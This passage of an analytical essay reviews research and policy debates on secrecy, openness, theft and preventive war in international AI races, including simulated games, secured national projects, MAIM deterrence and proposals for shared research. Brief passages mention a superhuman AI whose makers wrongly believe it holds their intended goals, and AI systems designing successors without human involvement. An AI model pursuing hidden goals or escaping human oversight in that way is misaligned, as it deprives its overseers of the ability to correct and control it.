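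Luck weakens the second effect because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. If two states are equal, know it and have an enmity of 1, the equations give a safety level of 2 ÷ *m*, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is then zero if *m* is 2, 60% if it is 5 and 80% if it is 10. When capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from weak states that gamble, and luck gives those states more chances to win. Openness is therefore safer in a race that depends heavily on luck.

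In one simulation, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information becomes the more dangerous condition once *m* passes about 6. But when *m* is infinite, as in the earlier model, the formulas give a risk of about 49% in both conditions for the same values.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and high when developers improve an existing technology. Frontier AI has elements of both, since a company can predict fairly well how a known method will improve with more chips, but not whether a new method will work. The model therefore doesn't settle whether AI developers should be more open with their rivals.

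The results also depend on whose mistakes can cause a disaster. In the basic version, only the winner's technology is dangerous. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests add to the danger, both states generally take fewer precautions, because each still bears the full loss of speed from its own caution but receives only part of the benefit. This version may fit AI better, because a company can cause harm with a model it uses internally even if a rival is ahead.

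### Real races and false information

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four historical cases, one for each combination of hidden or public capabilities and a small or large gap. The space race fits their argument well, because after the Soviet Union publicly launched its first satellite in October 1957, the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite less than four months later.

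Two of the paper's other cases are less convincing. It classifies South Africa's secret nuclear programme as having a small gap with a capable leader, although six bombs left South Africa far behind the superpowers. Its example of hidden capabilities with a large gap is the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. The missile race is a case of false information, which neither model includes.

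False information about a rival can be worse than none. In the worked example, a leader with a capability of 1.6 that wrongly believed its rival was at 1.4 instead of 0.4 would choose a safety level of 0.2. The risk would then be 80%, compared with 20% if the leader knew only its own capability and zero if it also knew its rival's. The Manhattan Project had a similar problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

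Both race models treat knowledge as all or nothing, whereas outsiders watching AI developers know some things much better than others. The models also fix each side's capability and knowledge at the start, so nobody can spy, publish results or catch up.

### How uncertainty can lead to preventive war

Races can also lead to preventive war. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model a state that can invest in weapons that would quickly shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and there is peace. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to finish the weapons in secret, before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

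A simplified calculation with invented figures shows the rival's reasoning. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden programme. It would lose 60 units if such a programme succeeded, and 10 by fighting a war certain to stop it. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 60, or 12, so war looks slightly better. But four out of five such wars would be against a state that had no programme, as in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

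Better monitoring can prevent that war. If the rival runs a search that would find 80% of hidden programmes and finds nothing, the probability of a hidden programme falls to about 5% and the expected loss from waiting falls to 3. If it believes the search would find only 10% of them, the probability falls only to about 18%. The expected loss from waiting is then 11, which is still greater than the loss from war. A state with no hidden programme can therefore be attacked because its rival believes it is good at concealment.

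Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2016 model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which the estimated time until a weapon is finished predicts preventive war better than whether a programme exists. That time would be particularly hard to estimate for AI.

The peaceful result in Debs and Monteiro requires a rival that can see the investment and credibly threaten to stop it. AI may meet neither condition. A data centre doesn't reveal its purpose, and destroying it would not stop a project that had copied its model weights elsewhere. Some strategists propose threatening sabotage instead of war, but that would also depend on finding the right target.

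Openness helps to prevent war in Debs and Monteiro's model, although it can make accidents more likely in the race models. These results are compatible because the first model concerns whether a rival knows that a programme exists, whereas teams in the race models already know that they are racing but may not know how strong the others are. A government could therefore declare its AI data centres to reassure rivals about secret projects while keeping its best model's abilities private. This might lower both risks, but only if rivals believed the declaration was complete.

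### When states reveal a secret capability

In the models discussed so far, governments can't choose what their rivals know. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) studies how a state decides whether to show a secret military capability. Revealing a capability may make it useless if it depends on a weakness that the enemy could fix, whereas a tank still works after an enemy learns about it. But a state can't deter rivals with a capability they don't know about, and they may not believe a claim without proof.

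In the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Austin Long gives two criteria for predicting whether a state will reveal a capability. A state is more likely to reveal one if it has other ways to do the same job, and if the enemy would need a long time to counter it. It is most likely to hide a unique capability that the enemy could counter quickly. When only one criterion is met, the decision is harder to predict.

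The main case is American tracking of Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s, this tracking gave the United States a unique warning of Soviet preparations for war, and American officials thought the Soviet Union could soon counter the tracking. They kept it secret until a spy ring in the US Navy revealed it. The Soviet Union then built longer-range missiles so that its submarines could stay closer to home, where it could protect them.

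By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its ability to track Soviet submarines, and naval leaders discussed this much more openly, including before Congress. They had become confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quieter submarines even if it knew about the problem. One former policymaker said the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military and industrial strength and make clear that it was too high to climb.

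*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives examples of one capability the United States hid and another it revealed. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly developed a way to interfere with Soviet command systems, called CANOPY WING. It kept the programme secret because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily. In 1983 it released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Revealing this capability was less risky because the United States had other ways to gather such intelligence, and changing the communications system would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet Union.

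Timing also affects whether a state reveals a capability. In a major war, the state will use it. In a crisis, the state might reveal it to make an opponent back down, but Long warns that the opponent could fix the weakness it exploits and reopen the dispute two years later. He thinks revealing a capability is most useful in a long peacetime competition, where it can influence what a rival builds.

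A state can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union know that its stealth aircraft were effective, but allegedly fed it false technical information. Green and Long cite a 1988 assessment in which the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Countering stealth was difficult anyway, so this does not prove that the deception worked. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise argues that states need not choose strictly between revealing and concealing.

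### Applying these criteria to AI

An AI model that finds unknown flaws in software is a good test of these criteria. A rival could repair a flaw within days of learning about it, so a state would have a strong reason to keep the flaw secret if it were the state's only way into an important network. The model's general ability to find flaws is harder to counter, because patching one flaw doesn't stop the model from finding another. A state could therefore announce the ability and keep the individual flaws secret.

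Even the announcement would weaken the threat, because a rival that knew of it could disconnect sensitive systems, replace old software or use its own AI models to search for flaws. How quickly it could do this would depend partly on how good those models were, so a state might reveal more to a rival far behind than to one only a few months behind. In the race models, knowing about a large gap is also less dangerous than knowing about a small one.

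OpenAI's mathematical proofs show that a developer can demonstrate an ability without revealing how it trained the model. Green and Long did not study companies, so this example is only a parallel to their work. A company that needs customers may reveal a capability that a government would hide.

Demonstrating a capability can encourage others to copy it as well as counter it. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses the spread of technology as a further risk in these decisions. This risk could be serious for AI, because a rival that learns something is possible can put more chips and researchers into the same problem.

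Secrecy also makes a capability less useful to its owner. Holmes points out that forces can't practise realistically with a weapon they must hide, so it may perform badly when they need it. Green and Long describe war games in which players without clearance had to trust that secret capabilities existed, which one designer called "magic pixie dust". If a government restricted an AI model to a very small group, it would probably find fewer of the model's faults and fewer good uses for it.

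The historical evidence for the two criteria is thin. Most of it comes from one rivalry and one long case study, and researchers can examine only capabilities that have become public. The account of CANOPY WING comes from East German intelligence sources. The criteria are a sensible way to think through a decision, but they don't predict how often states will reveal an AI capability.

### What players hid and stole in simulated races

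*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams, usually of two or three players, represented the American and Chinese governments and major technology companies, and competed to develop AI powerful enough to transform society.

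In each turn, a team chose up to two policy actions and decided how to divide its AI research. Teams chose without knowing what the others would do that turn, and could keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decided what happened. Each team had its own conditions for victory, but in some outcomes everybody lost.

Theft of model weights or training secrets was among the most common events, and teams widely used cyber operations for espionage. Companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Deception was common even after players agreed to slow down. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, and the losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying it.

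The race models leave out the possibility that a thief gains capability as well as information. In the worked example, if a rival raised its capability from 0.4 to 1.4 by stealing a model, and both sides knew about it, a safe race would become one with an 80% risk of disaster. The losing teams' use of force resembles the preventive wars that Debs and Monteiro describe, although the players could have learned that idea from the same literature.

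The games are weak evidence of what real governments and companies would do. The three facilitators had helped design the game and later wrote the paper with a fourth researcher, who led the discussion of their recollections. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so the paper's claims about what was common rely heavily on memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators may have steered the stories.

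The players were also an unusual group. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so, and many players came from circles already worried about AI risks. Of the 35 games held in person, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. The teams playing China may therefore have acted as foreigners expect the Chinese government to act.

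The rules may have encouraged secrecy and theft. Teams had a resource called "cyber power" and could act in secret, and the facilitator decided whether a theft succeeded. Players also knew the game would end within hours. A real government would have to consider retaliation and the loss of future agreements, so it might steal less often than the players did.

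## The dispute over secret AI projects

People who argue about secret AI projects often have different secrets in mind. Some mean a developer's training methods and model weights, while others mean how capable its best model is or whether the project exists at all. A developer can hide one of these and publish another, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it announced that its model Mythos Preview was strong at cyber attack but did not release the weights. It also matters who the secret is kept from, because voters and outside scientists may know nothing about a secret that foreign spies have already stolen.

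Most of the dispute concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Many participants assume the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, but others doubt this.

### The case for locking down methods and weights

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy. He thought superintelligence would decide military competition between states, so the United States had to build it before China. A lead would be of little use if China could copy the winning model. It would also do little for safety, because careful developers in America can't control a stolen copy running in China.

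In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner complained that AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than key defence projects. He argued that theft already mattered, even if current weights would soon be out of date, because companies were developing the methods that later models would need. At the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, stealing two years' worth of methods would be as useful to a rival as having nine times as many chips.

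Harris and Harris argue for a secured national project on similar grounds. A government could vet staff and suppliers more strictly than a company can, and use its own counterintelligence services. But they acknowledge that a project starting soon might install Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices in its own data centres if it used existing suppliers, and that moving production to the United States would take years. They think this calls for precautions and hard trade-offs, but not for abandoning the project.

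Critics doubt that developers could achieve such security without unacceptable trade-offs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider it implausible that a project could be secure against a superpower. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that defences strong enough to stop leading states would greatly slow research on both safety and capabilities. If strict security slowed a developer with a one-year lead by 20%, it would lose nearly five months of that lead over two years. The slowdown could still be worthwhile, since theft might wipe out the whole lead. Weaker defences can also keep out less capable thieves.

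Aschenbrenner's argument is about protecting methods and weights. A company could do everything he asks and still publish its best model's test scores.

### The case against training in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, now heads the AI Futures Project. In the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at all cognitive tasks. He expects that the first company to build AGI will keep it secret for months while using it to develop more powerful successors.

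He guesses that the public typically hears about a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for only six weeks before announcing it, though a capability may exist for some time before staff use it widely. He expects the delay to grow, because a company's leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a shutdown by the government. They would probably tell the president, though, because a whistleblower might alarm a president who knew nothing but would look like a traitor to one who already knew.

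Under these conditions, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI whose makers wrongly believe it has the goals they intended. Even if the AI worked as intended, a tiny group would control it and might use it to seize power.

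He thinks China would find out anyway, and compares this with the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That project also stayed hidden from Germany, so the comparison shows only that secrecy can fail against a rival while keeping a country's own institutions ignorant. Evidence of weak security at today's AI companies supports his view better. Aschenbrenner uses much the same evidence to argue for better security, so the disagreement depends partly on whether companies can improve their defences in time. If they can't, secrecy would mostly hide the project from the public.

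Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make rivals race harder, a danger that also appears in some of the race models. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. That may be too simple, since the United States sped up its space programme after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. A government that learned a rival had built AGI might likewise divert money and chips from other uses.

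Under his proposed compromise, companies would keep the weights secret but publish the rest of what outsiders need to judge the risk. The public would know what a company's best internal models could do and why the company thought they were safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety problem. Going from 40 reviewers to 10,000 would be a 250-fold increase, within his range, but outsiders would know less about the models and many would work on them only part-time.

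Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and says he is not confident in his recommendations. He doesn't discuss the risk that some of the 10,000 might work for a foreign government. That government could not take the weights this way, but it might train an imitation on a model's answers.

### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build AGI would defeat its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind the race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that rival governments are rational and know this.

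If China can spy on the American project, it can steal the results and keep pace. If it can't, it may conclude that the project threatens to make its nuclear weapons useless and attack before the project is finished, perhaps with a cyber operation or a limited strike on data centres and chip plants. Better security would therefore reduce the risk of theft but increase the risk of war. Putting everything on one guarded site would also give an attacker a single target.

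They consider three ways the United States might escape this trap:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then the United States would have no Chinese rival to race against.
- China might think it could win. But that would mean a close race, with no time to spare for safety.
- The United States might hide how close it was to success. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work, because energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers would all provide clues.

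The clues in the third case mostly reveal that a project exists and how large it is. They reveal much less about its progress, so progress may be easier to hide than Katzke and Futerman suggest. But hiding it would not necessarily prevent an attack, because a government that could see an enormous project but not its progress might attack on suspicion, as in the model of preventive war.

Other critics question whether AGI would give a state a decisive advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons or block every missile. The defender could use decoys and other ways to deliver its weapons, and the attacker could never test its plan realistically. In the same collection, the defence analyst Karl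 Mueller points out that governments act on what they believe, so a state that wrongly fears losing its nuclear deterrent could still attack.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) note that researchers disagree sharply about how likely such a war would be. They suggest that the United States could reduce the risk by showing rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which it could do without revealing its methods. But a promise made now may not bind a later president, and a penalty for breaking it that seems large today might seem trivial to a government with overwhelming power.

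Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence. They model the choice with illustrative payoffs: each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, a state should hold back when

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above about 11%. On these figures, even quite unreliable monitoring could support an agreement. But the result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 50%, and if it were above 10, racing would always be the better choice. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might well use one of the higher figures.

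### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect states to sabotage a rival that seems close to AI dominance. They want to turn this threat into a more stable form of deterrence, and call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

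A threatened state would start with mild interference and escalate to cyber attacks or even missile strikes if the rival carried on. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat is credible because the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily. They mainly want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement.

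Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would have to act before its rival succeeded, so it would need to know how close the rival was. Finding the data centres would not be enough, because they might only be serving customers. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues therefore relies on spying, supplemented by inspections and other transparency measures. They also think satellites would reveal a project built in a remote desert. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. This advice conflicts with Aschenbrenner's call to lock down the laboratories.

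The most direct criticism is that rivals may misjudge each other's progress when they can't see it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a powerful new model architecture (the model's basic design) and do nothing until it was too late. Arnold gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example of progress that chip counts didn't predict, and quotes a report that the model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

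He thinks efforts to see more of a rival's progress could also backfire. A government can't easily tell whether a foreign spy wants to monitor its progress or steal its methods. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to understate its progress, which makes its rival less willing to trust reassuring evidence. Each state might then strike first because it expects the other to.

Even a low error rate could be dangerous over several years. Suppose two states assess each other every month, and each wrongly concludes 1% of the time that its rival is about to succeed. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is about 70%. A false alarm need not lead to a missile strike, because the escalation ladder starts with milder steps, but the other side might retaliate against those too.

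*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the proposed red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and doubts that sabotage would stop a determined rival. An article from the Modern War Institute warns that governments may not recognise the critical threshold in time. David Abecassis of MIRI fears that a recursion could take only days or weeks. If so, a company could complete one during a release gap as short as Mythos Preview's.

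Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They say red lines can deter without being precise, since the United States has never specified exactly which cyber attacks would bring a nuclear response. They mainly argue that poor visibility is a problem with any race to superintelligence, and that an opaque race between heavily protected projects would be more likely to cause panic.

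Rejecting MAIM would not make rivals' AI projects any easier to detect. But the doctrine encourages governments to prepare sabotage, which might make them more willing to act on poor information. MAIM's success would depend on whether states agreed to inspections before one of them made a serious mistake.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that AGI itself is less dangerous than a long period in which states can't tell how close their rivals are to it. Her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other, which contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that faster and more open development could be safer than slow, secret development.

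She also expects AGI to help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, so that fewer crises start with a misunderstanding. That benefit is speculative, particularly because a government might not trust forecasts from a system its rival built.

Miles Brundage, who writes about AI policy, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects that by the end of 2027 AI will meet almost any reasonable definition of AGI for computer-based work. Someone who shares his forecast has much less reason to want a faster race.

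Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that important governments and companies can see test results and the scale of training, even if the model's design and training data stay private. A fast race without that openness would shorten the uncertain period but leave states less time to correct mistakes. She acknowledges that a state may lose out if it discloses its progress and a rival doesn't. Her safer race would therefore need a way to make disclosure mutual.

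### Opening the research to rivals

The United States and China could make disclosure mutual by opening their research to each other, as the AI Futures Project proposed in its *AI 2040* scenario, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July. The proposal, called Plan A, goes further than Kokotajlo's essay because it would also disclose research methods. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he wanted "total research transparency" instead of secretive projects.

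Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that this would let everyone see roughly anything an AI researcher could see, such as training code or model designs. Others could also run any experiment that one researcher could run. Weights and customer data would stay protected, and even the researchers would have no direct access to the weights.

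The author supports the idea partly because of METR's experience with a report on the risks of models at leading AI companies. METR had to show in advance that each question was clearly connected to risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company for a detailed description of its training. Companies could redact their answers, and for months only a few METR staff could discuss all the material. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints and having to ask, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" If the research were open, outsiders could look for problems they hadn't known to ask about and check whether companies were following agreed rules.

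Under Plan A, companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The author expects governments to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors. Supporters of faster AI development have also criticized Plan A. According to Semafor, they reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

Open methods would also help any project that stayed outside the agreement, because a covert project could catch up by reading the published research. Plan A tries to limit this by controlling chips and new methods, so its openness depends on governments' ability to find hidden projects.

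*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict dangerous research, limit the scale of training and verify that members comply. States would not have to publish all their methods, but inspectors would need to learn enough to recognise forbidden work.

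### Where the positions conflict

The table sorts the main positions by the three possible secrets.

| Position | Methods and weights | Capability levels | Existence of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Guard both like defence secrets | Not central to the argument | Not central to the argument |
| Kokotajlo's essay | Keep weights secret | Tell the public | Tell the public |
| Katzke and Futerman | Rivals may steal both | Secrecy might prevent an attack, but would probably fail | Too visible to hide |
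| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full security against a superpower is implausible | Rivals need to judge them | Satellites would reveal it |
| Kreps | Details can stay private | Key governments and companies should see them | Openness assumed |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Publish methods, guard weights | Open to all | Declare projects and search for hidden ones |

These positions differ most on methods, which Aschenbrenner wants to keep secret and Plan A would publish. None of them calls for publishing weights or relies on hiding that a very large project exists.

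There is more room for compromise on capability levels. A developer could report its best internal model's test scores without publishing its training code, which would meet part of Kokotajlo's demand and give rivals some of the information that MAIM requires. A rival could also use those scores to judge when a model was worth stealing or a project worth attacking. Unless inspectors had access to the developer's models, rivals would have to trust that it had tested the best one.
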